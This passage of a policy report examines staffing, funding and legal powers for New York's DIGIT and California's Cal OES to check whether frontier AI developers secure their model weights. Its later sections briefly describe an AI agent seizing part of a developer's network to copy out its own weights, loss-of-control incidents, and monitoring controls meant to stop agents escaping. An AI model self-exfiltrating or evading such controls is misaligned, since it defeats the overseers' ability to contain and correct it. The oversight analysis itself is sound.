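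Hochul has also involved two agencies outside DFS. The Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) runs computer systems for state agencies, so it would most naturally help build and protect DIGIT's own. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that DIGIT will receive incident reports through a secure portal. That portal could eventually hold sensitive information from every large developer, so protecting it matters, but this work would not help DIGIT judge how well a developer protects its weights.

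ITS may have some security staff to spare. Government Technology's *New York's Proposed Budget Would Add IT Staff for Cyber, AI* described a proposal in the previous year's budget to add hundreds of ITS employees, partly to strengthen its cyber team. The state's payroll records would better show how many ITS actually hired.

The other agency is the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, which has a Cyber Incident Response Team. Terry O'Leary, the division's acting commissioner, oversaw the team's launch as second-in-command, according to EIN Presswire's *Announcing DHSES and HESC Agency Appointments*. The team mainly helps local governments and public authorities. If criminals used a stolen model to attack a county's computers, the team could help the county recover and might learn how the criminals had used the model. It would be less useful for checking a developer's defenses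 before an attack.

New York could run this arrangement much as California runs Cal-CSIC, with several agencies contributing staff to one team. But New York has not published how many staff either agency will contribute, or whether any of them will help review developers' security. Those details would most likely appear in an agreement between DFS and the two agencies.

### How many specialists could DIGIT afford?

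The $10.4 million can give a rough idea of how many security specialists DIGIT could employ. The calculation depends on five assumptions, none of which the state has confirmed:

- Lawmakers renew the $10.4 million every year, and DIGIT spends all of it on the RAISE Act.
- Between 35 and 65 percent of the money goes to staff. The top of the range is close to the average for all state agencies in the governor's proposed budget, where personal service makes up $20.3 billion of $31.1 billion in operating costs. The bottom allows for an office that spends heavily on IT.
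- Each employee costs $250,000 a year, made up of a $150,000 salary and $100,000 in benefits and overhead.
- One employee in three is a security specialist. The others are lawyers, analysts who study different risks from AI, and administrators.
- Five to eight large developers register, the range Brookings estimated for California.

If half of DIGIT's budget went to staff, that $5.2 million would pay for about 21 people. If a third of them were specialists, the office would have about seven.

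| Share of budget spent on staff | Money for staff | Total staff | Security specialists | Specialists per developer, if eight register | Specialists per developer, if five register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $3.6 million | 15 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 50% | $5.2 million | 21 | 6.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 65% | $6.8 million | 27 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The reviews, evidence checks and tests described earlier would take about 1.2 specialists per developer. If five developers register, DIGIT could afford enough specialists in the two higher rows of the table. If eight register, it would fall slightly short even in the highest row. New York has therefore appropriated roughly enough money for a serious inspection team, even though DIGIT has no express power to inspect.

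The $250,000 is a reasonable average for DFS, whose 2025 budget is about $254,000 per employee, though that includes rent, computers and everything else the department buys. Other state posts cost less. The same adopted budget provides $1.7 million for ten enforcement staff at the Office of Cannabis Management, or $170,000 each. At $170,000 each, the amount in the middle row would pay for about ten security specialists. But specialists who could earn several times a state salary at an AI company may not accept $150,000. If each one cost $400,000, DIGIT could afford only about four.

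The share of staff who are specialists matters even more. If only one employee in ten had a security background, the middle row would show two specialists instead of seven. DIGIT might easily end up with that mix, because it needs people to process registrations, read risk summaries and answer the public. If all five to eight developers file quarterly, DIGIT will receive 20 to 32 summaries a year. Hochul is also considering additions to the law, including a "kill switch" for AI models, which could take up staff time before DIGIT has finished hiring.

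DIGIT would have to pay outside testers from the money left after paying its staff, which is $5.2 million in the middle row. Testing five developers, estimated earlier at $3.2 million a year, would leave $2 million for IT and other expenses. Testing eight would take $5.1 million a year and leave almost nothing.

DIGIT's first year will differ from the table. A specialist who starts on December 1 will cost only about $83,000 before the fiscal year ends, so the office could easily have money left over. It could spend some of that on equipment or short contracts, but it could not safely promise anyone a permanent job based on one year's savings. The governor's next budget, due in early 2027, should give a better idea of DIGIT's permanent size.

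### Whether charges on developers could raise the budget

The RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to cover DIGIT's operating costs. If they shared the full $10.4 million equally, each would pay between $1.3 million and $2.1 million a year. If the budget doubled to roughly what Hochul first requested, each would pay between about $2.7 million and $4.2 million. Even $4.2 million is less than 1 percent of the smallest covered company's revenue.

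Expanding the office would be unusually easy for lawmakers because taxpayers don't fund it, so the money would not have to come from schools or hospitals. DFS already pays for its supervision of banks and insurers largely by charging them. DIGIT could make a strong case for a larger team by showing how many filings it had received and how few it had been able to check.

DIGIT cannot hire more staff just by charging developers more, because New York's constitution prohibits the state from spending money from its funds without an appropriation, even when the money comes from a charge on industry. Lawmakers therefore decide how much DIGIT may spend. The governor's 2026–27 proposal included language allowing unlimited transfers of appropriation authority, which could have made it easier to move money to DIGIT during the year. The final appropriation bill would show whether lawmakers accepted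 that language.

DIGIT can also charge AI developers only for its work under the RAISE Act, not for its work on social media or algorithmic pricing. Because so few companies pay, each has a good reason to check its charges closely. If two developers merged or one stopped operating in New York, the remaining companies would have to pay more to support the same team.

A federal legal challenge could threaten DIGIT's funding and hiring. In December 2025 President Trump ordered an AI Litigation Task Force to be set up to contest state laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. If a court blocked the RAISE Act, DIGIT would probably lose its power to charge developers. Even the risk of a challenge could make recruiting harder, since experienced engineers might hesitate to leave secure jobs for an office that depends on a law the federal government may try to overturn.

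## Does DFS's record of supervising banks' cybersecurity carry over to AI developers?

DFS has regulated the cybersecurity of banks and insurers since 2017, so DIGIT's colleagues have years of practice in checking companies' security claims. But they rely on legal powers that DIGIT mostly lacks. DFS can examine a bank and fine it for leaving out a required control, while the RAISE Act doesn't expressly let DIGIT do either to an AI developer.

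### The Cybersecurity Division and its examiners

DFS announced its Cybersecurity Division on May 22, 2019, two years after its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, took effect. The division enforces the regulation, advises on examinations, issues guidance and investigates incidents, according to Paul, Weiss' *New York DFS Creates New Cybersecurity Division*. The division's first head, Justin Herring, had run the cybercrime unit at the US Attorney's Office in New Jersey, where his cases included national security threats.

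DFS has not published the division's headcount. The simplest way to get it would be a public-records request for the division's organization chart, which would be more useful if it distinguished engineers from lawyers. The nearest available figure comes from an undated case study by SecurityScorecard, which sells cybersecurity ratings. It described a small team of DFS examiners who could assess only about 300 of more than 3,000 licensed institutions a year, or each institution about once every ten years. SecurityScorecard was advertising the product DFS had bought to fill this gap, so it had a reason to make the gap look large. DIGIT would not have this problem, because it could visit five to eight developers every year if it had the power to do so.

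DFS's regular examiners do much of the checking. They cover cybersecurity in every routine examination and are extensively trained in it, according to Hinshaw's *Validating Cyber Compliance in Light of the First DFS Enforcement Action*. In 2022, they focused on problems from earlier examinations, whether the company had certified its compliance, and any security incidents, including unreported ones. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *NY DFS Cybersecurity Symposium* (2022) also describes two new tools. One was an online questionnaire on 11 topics, such as authentication and incident response. The other was SecurityScorecard's ratings, which use publicly visible signs such as how quickly a company patches its software.

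Examiners also visit companies and question their staff. These examinations amount to a document review and at least part of an evidence check, but DFS leaves technical tests to the companies.

### What Part 500 requires

Part 500 applies to companies that operate under a license or similar authorization from DFS. DFS amended it in November 2023 and phased in the changes over two years. Each company must assess its own cybersecurity risks at least once a year and base its defenses on the results. For larger companies, the main requirements are:

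- Controls that include encryption, limits on who can access what, records of activity on the company's systems, and a plan for responding to incidents. Since November 2025, companies have also had to use multi-factor authentication (a second login step, such as approving a request on a phone) for anyone who accesses their systems, unless the security chief approves an equally strong alternative in writing.
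- A penetration test at least once a year, from both inside and outside the company's network.
- Independent audits, which Protiviti's *The NYDFS Part 500 Cybersecurity Audit Requirement* traces to the 2023 amendment. These apply only to the largest companies, and the auditors may be the company's own employees if they can work independently.
- A yearly filing, due by April 15, in which the top executive and the security chief either certify that the company materially complied or admit that it didn't. The company must keep the supporting records for five years.
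- Notice to DFS within 72 hours of determining that a reportable incident has occurred.

DFS can fine companies that break these rules. In its first case, against the title insurer First American, it claimed a maximum of $1,000 per violation and counted about 255 million violations, according to Hinshaw. The theoretical maximum was therefore about $255 billion. First American settled in 2023 for $1 million.

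DFS wrote Part 500 for financial companies, but some of it would fit model weights well. The regulation protects "nonpublic information", which includes business information whose disclosure would seriously harm the company (Herring, 2022). If an AI developer were a DFS licensee, its weights would almost certainly qualify.

The 72-hour rule fits AI developers less well. The slides list two kinds of reportable event: those the company must report to another government body, and those reasonably likely to do material harm to its normal operations. Theft of customer data often falls under the first because other laws require companies to report it. But if a spy quietly copied a developer's weights, the company could carry on as usual and might not have to tell any other agency. DFS might therefore not hear about the theft, even if it applied Part 500 to AI developers unchanged.

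### How weaknesses came to light

In November 2026, DFS announced a $2 million settlement with Rocket Mortgage, the country's largest mortgage lender. LaMantia (2026), in *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties*, reports that DFS learned of six unreported break-ins only when its examiners visited the company in October 2021. All six involved employees' email accounts. In three cases, a software migration had left the accounts without multi-factor authentication, and in the other three, employees approved the attacker's login request. Insurance Journal's *New York Fines Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper $6.75M for Cybersecurity Violations* (2026) counts seven late reports, some more than a year late.

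DFS fined Mr. Cooper, a mortgage company that Rocket had since bought, $4.75 million on the same day. Attackers had phoned its help desk, pretended to be employees and obtained temporary passwords. The breach exposed data on 14.7 million current and former customers. DFS investigated afterward and found that Mr. Cooper had gone almost four years without a comprehensive risk assessment. If DFS examined the company during those years, its examiners missed or tolerated a gap they could have found by asking for the latest assessment.

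Two smaller cases in 2026 also followed attacks. Delta Dental's insurers paid $2.25 million after a 2023 breach involving MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, according to Willkie's *NYDFS reaches $2.25 million cybersecurity settlement with Delta Dental* (2026). Order Express, a money transmitter, reported a ransomware attack that locked just over half of its servers. DFS then found that the company's risk assessment had been too weak to base a security program on, according to Orrick's *NYDFS settles with money transmitter for $250K over alleged cybersecurity regulation violations* (2026).

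In one case, DFS examiners found weak defenses themselves. Orrick's *Top 5 Takeaways from NYDFS $1.2 Million Fine in Cybersecurity Case* (2023) explains that they identified problems with a cryptocurrency trading platform's security program during examinations in 2018 and 2020. DFS's list of settlements identifies the platform as bitFlyer USA.

| Company | Main failing | How DFS found out | Penalty | Time from discovery to penalty |
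|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Mortgage | Unreported break-ins; gaps in multi-factor authentication | Its own examination, after the break-ins | $2 million | About 5 years |
| Mr. Cooper | No full risk assessment for almost 4 years | After a breach | $4.75 million | About 3 years |
| Delta Dental | Poor incident-response procedures | After a breach | $2.25 million | About 3 years |
| Order Express | Inadequate risk assessment | After a ransomware attack | $250,000 | Almost 4 years |
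| bitFlyer USA | Several problems with its security program | Its own examinations | $1.2 million | About 3 years after the second examination |

Two settlements from 2025 fit the same pattern. Healthplex, a dental-insurance business, paid $2 million after a phishing attack that it reported more than four months late, and it had to strengthen its defenses with the help of an independent auditor (Willkie, 2025). Eight auto insurers agreed to pay more than $19 million after attackers took driver's license numbers through their online quote forms and agent portals. DFS investigated that case jointly with the Attorney General (Orrick, 2025), so the two offices have experience working together.

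Of these six enforcement actions from 2025 and 2026, counting the auto insurers as one, only Rocket's came from an examination. This probably understates how often examiners find weaknesses, because when they find one before anybody exploits it, the company may fix it without the public ever hearing about it. In September 2026, DFS published a list of common weaknesses it had identified through examinations, investigations and interviews. They include inventories that fail to show where a company's sensitive information is stored, especially in the cloud, according to Mondaq's *New York State Department Of Financial Services Issues New Guidance*.

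### The Comptroller's audit

DFS's supervision of cryptocurrency companies resembles DIGIT's work in that DFS has had to build up expertise in an unfamiliar technology. These companies have needed a DFS license, known as a BitLicense, since 2015. In an audit published in January 2024 and covering July 2018 to July 2023, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli found only "limited assurance" that DFS was supervising them adequately, according to PYMNTS's *New York State Comptroller Raises Concerns About Crypto-Focused BitLicense Program*.

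CoinDesk's *New York's Crypto BitLicense Oversight Criticized by State's Comptroller* (2024) reports that auditors found missing background information on applicants, long gaps between DFS's risk assessments and its approvals, and insufficient cybersecurity compliance among the companies DFS had licensed. The auditors called for more timely examinations and continuous monitoring of licensees' cybersecurity.

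DFS replied that the problems predated its current leadership and that it had addressed them, but the auditors answered that several remained. Both sides seem to agree that the early years went badly. In *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2025 Executive Budget*, Harris (2024), then DFS's superintendent, told lawmakers that when she arrived about two years earlier, the department was underfunded, had high turnover and used decades-old technology. She said its cryptocurrency unit had since grown from a handful of employees to more than 60.

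The audit covered only cryptocurrency companies, so it does not show how well DFS supervises banks' cybersecurity. But it is a warning about new programs, because DFS had been issuing cryptocurrency licenses for years before it had a large specialist team. DIGIT will start receiving reports in January 2027 with very few staff.

### Reasons to put AI oversight in DFS

DFS's most useful habit is checking what companies certify. In 2020, its examiners asked the security chief of Residential Mortgage Services to confirm that the company had had no incidents to report. The security chief then disclosed that an intruder had broken into an employee's email 18 months earlier, as NYU's *First Resolution by the DFS Under Its Cyber Rules Highlights the Risks* (2021) recounts. Regulation Tomorrow adds that the company had certified its compliance for 2019 during the examination. An agency that only filed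 certificates would have recorded the company as compliant. In its *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, DFS likewise tells the companies it supervises that a supplier's certification is not enough by itself to show that the supplier is secure.

Many attacks on weights could also begin like attacks on banks. The trick that worked on Mr. Cooper's help desk could work on an AI developer's, and the attacker might get an engineer's password. A DFS examiner would know how to check for this. She could choose 20 recent password resets and ask how the help desk had confirmed each caller's identity. If the help desk had skipped the check for four of them, she would have good reason to doubt the developer's claim that it can stop ordinary criminals, even if she knew nothing about training models.

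DFS can also pass on warnings quickly. On August 11, 2026, it alerted the companies it supervises to an ongoing attack on IT management software, a day after the software's maker told its own customers. Cooley's *NYDFS Issues Real-Time Alert on Software Exploitation* calls this a notable departure from the department's usual practice. DIGIT could do the same for AI developers without new legal powers.

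DFS also has advantages in funding and independence. It is used to charging an industry for its own supervision, and its cryptocurrency unit shows that it can recruit for an unusual specialty when lawmakers provide the money. Its examiners don't depend on companies' goodwill, because DFS can fine banks that fail to report incidents, whereas Cal-CSIC must persuade organizations to share information. The main alternative in New York, the state's emergency-services division, has much less experience regulating unwilling companies.

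DFS itself made a weaker public case for the job. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow pointed to the department's rules on how financial companies adopt AI, according to the governor's office. An examiner who checks whether an insurer's AI treats customers fairly learns very little about how to stop someone from stealing the model.

### Reasons to doubt that the experience is enough

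DFS has focused mostly on criminals and customer data. Its recent cases involve phishing, ransomware and stolen personal information. The department also knows something about state attackers, and in 2021 it published a report on the SolarWinds espionage campaign and how financial institutions had responded. But the whole industry knew about the campaign by then. It would be much harder to judge whether a company could detect a spy nobody else had noticed.

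Part 500 would not establish how strong a developer's defenses should be either. It requires particular controls, but each company decides how to apply many of them based on its own risk assessment, for which DFS requires no specific framework. Two companies with very different defenses could therefore both comply. DFS's examiners are used to judging whether a company has managed its risks sensibly, but they have never had to decide whether one meets RAND's SL4.

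Weights are also harder to guard than customer records in some ways. A bank employee normally looks up one customer at a time, so an attempt to copy a million records stands out. An AI developer's servers have to load the whole model every time they start, so an examiner who saw complete copies in a log would need to know which were routine. Encryption protects the files in storage, but the chips usually have to work with decrypted weights. Multi-factor authentication can stop a person with a stolen password, but not an automated program that already has permission to read the files. An examiner could therefore confirm that all of these controls were in place and still miss the easiest way to steal the model.

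Cloud companies present another difficulty. Herring's slides listed Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft as examples of suppliers that DFS did not regulate directly. Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT will probably oversee Google as a developer of its own models, but it will gain no clear authority over the part of Google that rents computers to other developers, even if those computers hold the other developers' weights.

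The most important difference is that a bank can limit the damage after a theft, while a developer cannot cancel a stolen copy of its weights. A bank can cancel stolen card numbers, reset passwords and refund customers. Customers are still harmed, but DFS can use the case to teach thousands of other companies. If a developer's weights were stolen, a penalty three to five years later might deter other developers from neglecting their security, but the thief would already have had years to use the model.

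### Which Part 500 tools DIGIT could use

The arguments on both sides partly depend on what DIGIT is allowed to do under its own statute. The table is based on the assumption that courts would accept the broad reading of DIGIT's power to require reports but would not let it set security standards or order inspections.

| Tool DFS uses for financial companies | Could DIGIT use it for AI developers? |
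|---|---|
| List of required controls | No, but it could probably ask developers which controls they have |
| Yearly certification | Probably, as a signed report on whether the developer followed its own framework |
| Yearly penetration test | It could probably require a summary of tests the developer had run, but not a new test |
| Independent audit | It could probably ask for the results of any audit, but not require one |
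| 72-hour incident notice | Yes, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury |
| Security questionnaire | Probably |
| Security ratings based on public information | Yes, without the developer's permission |
| On-site examination | No express power |
| Fines for weak security | No; the Attorney General may sue over a broken framework or a false statement |

DIGIT could use the ratings immediately, but they would help least because, like Cal-CSIC's scans, they would show little about what an intruder could do inside a developer's network.

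The questionnaire would help more if DIGIT rewrote it. DIGIT could replace a question about where a bank keeps customer data with one about every system that stores or loads weights, including rented ones. It could also ask when each system last had a penetration test, and compare developers' answers. If four developers tested their training clusters every year and a fifth never had, DIGIT would have good reason to question the fifth, even if no standard required testing.

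Certification would be much less useful without examinations. Named executives at a bank sign a certificate each year, and DFS can examine the bank to check what they certified and impose a fine if it is false. DIGIT could probably get signed certificates from developers, and the Attorney General could sue over a materially false one. But Residential Mortgage's certificate looked fine until examiners questioned its security chief. If DIGIT cannot examine developers, it may not learn that a certificate is wrong until there is a whistleblower or a breach.

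DFS might sometimes see part of a developer's defenses through a related company. For example, a developer's payments subsidiary might hold a New York money-transmitter license and rely on its parent's security program. DFS's guidance requires the subsidiary to make the parts of the program it relies on available for examination. Examiners could then look at shared systems, such as the help desk and employee logins, where a weakness could expose weights as well as payments. They would have a much weaker case for looking at the AI cluster if the subsidiary didn't use it. A developer without a licensed subsidiary could avoid this kind of examination.

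## Could outside assessors or new powers make up for what the agencies lack?

Outside assessors could do most of the technical work that Cal OES and DIGIT can't do themselves, but neither state can yet make a developer give them access. California has passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, though neither requires any company to hire an auditor. In late 2026, lawmakers and advisers proposed stronger powers in both states. Even if those proposals become law, each agency will need a few people who know enough about security to tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one.

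### California's AI auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Both laws give the work to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which includes the Department of Technology, rather than to Cal OES.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the law's text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so an audit of the security practices that a framework promises should qualify. But if a framework promises only "appropriate safeguards", it is hard to say which controls the law requires, and the auditor has little to check.

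Registration with GovOps is weak evidence that an auditor is competent. An auditor sends GovOps its business details, any certifications, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and an operating procedure that names the standards it uses. The auditor must make sure its team has the right skills, but the law doesn't require GovOps to test those skills. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards. Accountants are good at checking whether a company followed a rule all year, but few would know how an intruder might move through a cluster of AI chips.

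SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary grade of auditor, the independent verification organization (IVO), which GovOps has recognized as expert in assessing the risks an AI system poses. This wording, from CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), best fits firms that test whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Theft is a risk to the model, not one the model poses, so a firm could perhaps become an IVO without employing anyone who has secured a data center. But GovOps must also consider whether an applicant's staff have "sufficient technical expertise", and it could use that criterion to require security specialists for security work. Its procedures for suspending an IVO must account for lapses in the IVO's own cybersecurity, which could expose its clients' defenses.

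An earlier version of SB 813 would have done more for weight security. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a new state commission would have published minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, including their security. Lawmakers later dropped the commission and its standards. GovOps will write criteria for choosing assessors, but the law doesn't require anyone in state government to decide how secure a developer's weights should be.

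Developers also control the assessors' access. SB 813 expressly does not require a company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, though it offers a modest incentive to do so. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) interprets this to mean that a court may treat the audit as a mitigating factor, but calls the phrase unclear.

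The assessors' findings go to the company. Under AB 1405, an audit report must list any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. Cal OES would want to know about those gaps, but the auditor must give the report only to the company it audited. An IVO's annual report to GovOps and the legislature covers its methods, funding and governance, and need not include what it found at any developer. GovOps may obtain information when it investigates a complaint against a registered auditor, so it might occasionally see an audit file, but only to judge the auditor.

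The system will also take time to start. The two laws gave GovOps until 2028 and 2029, but Newsom brought those dates forward in an executive order on September 18, 2026. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that GovOps must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the registry by December 1, 2027. Firms then have to apply, so an IVO is unlikely to begin work at a developer before the second half of 2027. CalMatters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will commit to third-party monitoring, and voluntary assessments could start sooner.

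### Binghamton, the federal center and Illinois

New York's Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, has $55 million in donations and capital funding. Capital funding normally pays for buildings and equipment, so the total doesn't show how many researchers the center can employ. The university's budget for the center would show that, and job postings for the center would show whether it plans to hire security engineers.

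The center can use only what companies disclose publicly, so it can help DIGIT with little beyond document review. Its researchers could compare successive versions of each framework and point out commitments that had been removed. This would help DIGIT, but document review is the part of the work it can most easily do itself.

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, under voluntary agreements with developers. Testing whether a model can break into other people's computers is different from testing whether its developer can keep intruders out, though both are called "cybersecurity". CAISI had $10 million in fiscal 2026, slightly less than DIGIT's budget. A later figure would appear in the explanatory statement for the Commerce Department's fiscal 2027 appropriation.

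As a federal office, CAISI can consult intelligence agencies about how foreign governments steal technology, which no state body or private auditor can easily do. If it assessed weight security, it could simulate attacks by foreign governments more realistically than a commercial firm could. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act entitles a state to CAISI's help or findings.

| Body | Who pays | Access to developers | Weight security | Earliest start |
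|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered auditor (California) | Usually the company it audits | Whatever the company allows | Yes, where the framework makes specific promises | Registry work due by December 1, 2027 |
| IVO (California) | Usually the company it assesses | Whatever the company allows | Possible, but the criteria stress risks from models | Criteria due by May 1, 2027 |
| Binghamton center (New York) | Donations and capital funding | Public documents only | Only what companies publish about it | Once it has staff, since many frameworks are already public |
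| CAISI (federal) | Congress | Voluntary agreements | It mainly tests what models can do | Already testing models |

Illinois requires independent audits under SB 315, its frontier AI law. Those audits could help California and New York because a company normally protects its weights with one security program, whichever state is asking. DIGIT might be able to adopt a rule requiring developers to send it their Illinois audit reports, but Cal OES could only ask for them.

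How much either agency would learn depends on the scope of the audit. If auditors only confirm that a developer followed its framework, they could approve a weak security program that the developer had described accurately. An auditor required to judge whether security is adequate would have to consider which attackers could defeat it. Readers can check the audit section of SB 315 for that requirement, who pays the auditor, and when the first report is due.

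### Paying the assessor

A company that chooses and pays its own assessor can choose a different one next year. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says she has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." In the same article, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

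California's new laws address only some of auditors' conflicts of interest. An IVO may not accept a fee that depends on its findings, and a registered auditor may not evaluate its own work. Anyone who had material responsibility for a developer's security must wait 12 months after leaving before auditing it. But an auditor that hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient, even if its current fee is fixed. Individual auditors who hope for a well-paid job at the developer also have an incentive to please it. AB 1405 bars them from seeking such a job during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from accepting one for a year afterward, but lawmakers removed that rule.

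Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool the money that pays evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. At the prices assumed earlier, eight testers working for 24 weeks every three years would cost $640,000 a year per developer. If each developer paid that amount into a fund and a state agency picked the testers, no developer could punish a harsh report by hiring someone else. However, a poor choice by the agency could affect every developer's test.

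In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked companies to admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as the company's own safety staff. That might not be enough to assess weight security, because a safety researcher who studies how a model behaves may have no reason to see the systems that store its weights. An assessor would need access comparable to that of the company's security team.

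Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues concluded that organizations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy a law. He also thinks a mandate can make it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. This is a fair objection to a long checklist, but a voluntary system has a worse problem with weight security, because the developers with the weakest defenses have the most to lose by inviting someone to test them.

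### Choosing assessors and noticing weak work

An agency that relies on outside assessors still has to select them, read their reports and notice when one has done a poor job. The estimate below assumes five to eight developers and six assessment firms. The amounts of work are also assumptions, and regulators that already supervise outside security testers would be the best source of actual figures.

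| Task | Work | Person-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting assessors | 2 people × 3 weeks for each of six firms, every two years | 18 |
| Reading reports | 2 people × 3 weeks for each developer, every year | 30–48 |
| Repeating part of the assessment | 3 people × 4 weeks for each developer, every year | 60–96 |

The total is 108 to 162 person-weeks, or about 2.5 to 3.7 full-time specialists. At $250,000 each, they would cost roughly $600,000 to $900,000 a year. Outside assessors could therefore cut the number of specialists an agency needs by more than half, from the 6 to 9.5 estimated earlier. DIGIT could afford this several times over. Cal OES's request for $618,000 is close to the low end of the range, but that money must also pay for the two reporting channels that SB 53 requires.

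Staff expertise matters as much as staff numbers. A reader with the right background would notice in the report that the testers had spent 22 of their 24 weeks on the office network and only two on the systems that hold the weights. A general policy analyst might see only that the company had passed. The agency should have at least one person who has run security tests, one who has managed large cloud systems, and one who understands how spies recruit or pressure employees. A team of three might be just enough to cover those subjects.

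The estimate includes repeating part of the work because some weak assessments look convincing on paper. If the agency rechecked ten randomly chosen controls that the assessor had approved, it would have about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one wrong approval when one in five was wrong, but only about a 40 percent chance when one in twenty was. The agency would need access to the developer's systems to recheck the controls.

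Comparing two assessors' findings can also help the agency estimate how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose one assessor finds ten weaknesses in a developer's defenses and another, working separately, finds eight, four of which are the same. The second assessor found four of the first's ten, or 40 percent. If its eight findings are also 40 percent of all the weaknesses, there are about 20 in total. Together the assessors found 14, so about six remain undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because some weaknesses are easy for any assessor to find and others are hard for any assessor to find. If the second assessor had found none of the first's ten, the agency would know that neither report was close to complete.

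GovOps would need to review existing certificates just as carefully. SB 813 tells GovOps to reduce duplicated work where practicable by accepting reports that companies prepared for substantially similar requirements. Mondaq suggests that companies may be able to reuse audits under general frameworks such as SOC 2, a common report on a company's internal controls. A SOC 2 report might show that a developer promptly removes departing employees' accounts, but it would not normally show whether a skilled intruder could reach the weights. Someone at GovOps would have to recognize the difference.

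### California's November recommendations

In the September executive order, Newsom also asked for recommendations on stronger AI laws. GovOps prepared them in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts, and the governor released the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists recommendations for state-set baseline standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and authority to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom's position has changed considerably since 2024, when he vetoed a bill with mandatory outside audits and a shutdown requirement.

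Licensed IVOs would turn the state's safety, security and transparency standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. The last recommendation is the most valuable for weight security, because California would then have both a standard and evidence to compare with it. Much would still depend on how lawmakers wrote the access rules. UA.News describes "sufficient access to the models", but an assessor can have complete access to a model through an ordinary login without seeing where the developer keeps its weights.

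According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state could revoke the license of an assessor that lacked independence or expertise. The report also suggests considering whether officials should assign assessors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. The report also recommends giving contractors the whistleblower protection that lawmakers removed from SB 53.

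Another recommendation would widen incident reporting and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. This would help with stolen weights only if lawmakers also dropped the requirement that someone die or be injured. The executive order focused on loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face hack, and a bill that added only those could still leave out a quiet theft by human spies.

A shutdown order would do little after a theft, because the thief's copy would keep running. It might help earlier, for example if an AI agent had taken over part of a developer's network and was trying to send its own weights out. To issue the order, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and the developer could challenge it in court after it took effect. Someone in state government would have to assess technical evidence within hours. Cal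 OES would investigate after each shutdown and update its safety guidance, a large new task for an agency that asked for two positions under SB 53.

The recommendations provide no money or positions because they are not binding, and lawmakers would have to turn them into bills. The report proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud-computing service. Even if lawmakers redirected the money to oversight, a 10 percent surcharge on the testing costs estimated earlier would raise only $320,000 to $510,000 a year, enough for one or two specialists. Surcharges on audits of other risks would raise more.

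Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7. Newsom leaves office in January, so the outcome will depend more on Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". His promise doesn't include mandatory assessors, who would do more for weight security than either measure. New positions at Cal OES or GovOps could first appear in the budget that the governor must propose by January 10, 2027.

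### OpenAI's proposal and RAISE Act 2.0

OpenAI proposed in August that SB 53 be amended to add duties on monitoring and internal security controls. An AI agent that can't escape those controls would find it harder to copy its own weights to an outside server. Some of the same measures, such as strict limits on which machines can contact the internet, would also slow a human intruder.

But those changes are aimed at the developer's own models. A company could monitor every agent closely and still lose its weights to a bribed engineer. Cal OES would presumably receive any additional reports and the Attorney General would enforce the new duties, as under current law. Neither change would by itself let Cal OES inspect the monitoring system. The proposal is a company's suggestion and comes with no public money, so lawmakers would have to provide any staff in a bill or budget.

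New York's proposal would give the state more to do. Under RAISE Act 2.0, which State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced in late October, state-licensed "frontier examiners" would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*). Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, wants examiners with enough technical knowledge that companies can't "run circles around them". He said the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face hack had only a few days and limited access.

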